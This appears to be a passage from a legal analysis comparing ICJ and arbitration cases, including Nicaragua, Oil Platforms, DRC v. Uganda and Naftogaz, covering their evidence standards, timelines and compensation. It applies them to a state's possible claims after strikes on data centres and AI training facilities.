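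A claimant cannot count on the Court to make the respondent disclose secret files. Britain refused to show the Court some naval orders in the Corfu Channel case, and Serbia blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes. The judges did not treat the withholding as decisive against either government. A claimant may also have to reveal its own intelligence sources to meet the standard of proof.

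A claimant could argue that destroying processors is less grave than genocide and should require less proof. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court did not set a clear standard of proof for armed attacks, and Judge Higgins criticised it for that. But it found "highly suggestive" evidence about a mine insufficient, so even a lower standard would probably be demanding.

The most useful evidence often comes from the accused state. In Nicaragua's case, the Court gave particular weight to officials' statements that went against their own government's interests, and it held the United States responsible for mines that hired agents had laid on American instructions. In the Congo's case against Uganda, it gave special attention to testimony that a Ugandan judge had heard in a public inquiry. A leak, a boast or a parliamentary investigation in the attacking state could therefore help a claimant more than a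 technical report the claimant had commissioned.

### How long the cases took

The table gives the main dates in four cases.

| Case | Filed | Interim order | Jurisdiction | Merits | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. United States | 9 April 1984 | 10 May 1984 | 26 November 1984 | 27 June 1986 | None (dropped in 1991) |
| Oil Platforms | 2 November 1992 | None | 12 December 1996 | 6 November 2003 | None |
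| DRC v. Uganda | 23 June 1999 | 1 July 2000 | No separate judgment | 19 December 2005 | 9 February 2022 |
| Naftogaz v. Russia (Crimea) | October 2016 | None | February 2019, with liability | February 2019 | April 2023 |

Nicaragua's case was the fastest of the three at the ICJ, taking just over two years and two months from filing to the merits judgment. The United States stopped taking part, which removed a round of written argument and probably shortened the case. The same stages took 11 years in *Oil Platforms*, where Iran and the United States both took a full part and a counter-claim added to the delay.

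The Congo could have had its interim order against Uganda earlier. It waited almost a year after filing its case to ask for one, until Ugandan and Rwandan troops were fighting in Kisangani. Twelve days later, the judges ordered both the Congo and Uganda to refrain from armed action. In 2005 the court found that Uganda had not complied.

Settling the compensation took most of the time in that case. The Congo returned to the Court only in 2015, after talks had failed. Besides the $40 million for property, the $325 million award included $225 million for harm to people and $60 million for natural resources. Uganda was to pay in five yearly instalments, the last due in September 2026.

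Two of the Congo's failed claims resemble those a state would want to bring after a strike on a data centre. The Congo asked for nearly $100 million for damage to its national electricity company. The judges rejected this claim for lack of evidence, and remarked that the government should have been able to get records from a company so close to it. They also rejected a claim of more than $5.7 billion for wider harm to the economy, because the Congo had not shown a sufficiently direct link to Uganda's conduct. A state that sued over a cloud outage could expect its estimates of lost growth to be treated the same way.

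Naftogaz won its award six and a half years after it started the investment arbitration, compared with more than 22 years for the Congo, but Naftogaz is still trying to collect the money.

An attacked company would normally rebuild long before any of these cases reached a judgment on the merits. After the strikes of March 2026, Amazon said that fully restoring its services would probably take months, according to SMEX. In September, about six months after the attack, it gave notice that some data was permanently lost. Even a case as fast as Nicaragua's would still have been waiting for a ruling on jurisdiction at that point.

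There seems to be no comparable public figure for an interrupted AI training run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains. If a recent copy survives in another building and enough spare processors are available, the developers lose only the work done since that copy and the time it takes to move. If the only copies were in the destroyed building, they have to start again. Building a new facility could take even longer if its owner had to wait for chips or a power connection.

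An interim order is the only ruling that could come while a rival was still gaining an advantage from the attack. It could bar the attacking state from striking the replacement site, but it would not restore the lost months of training.
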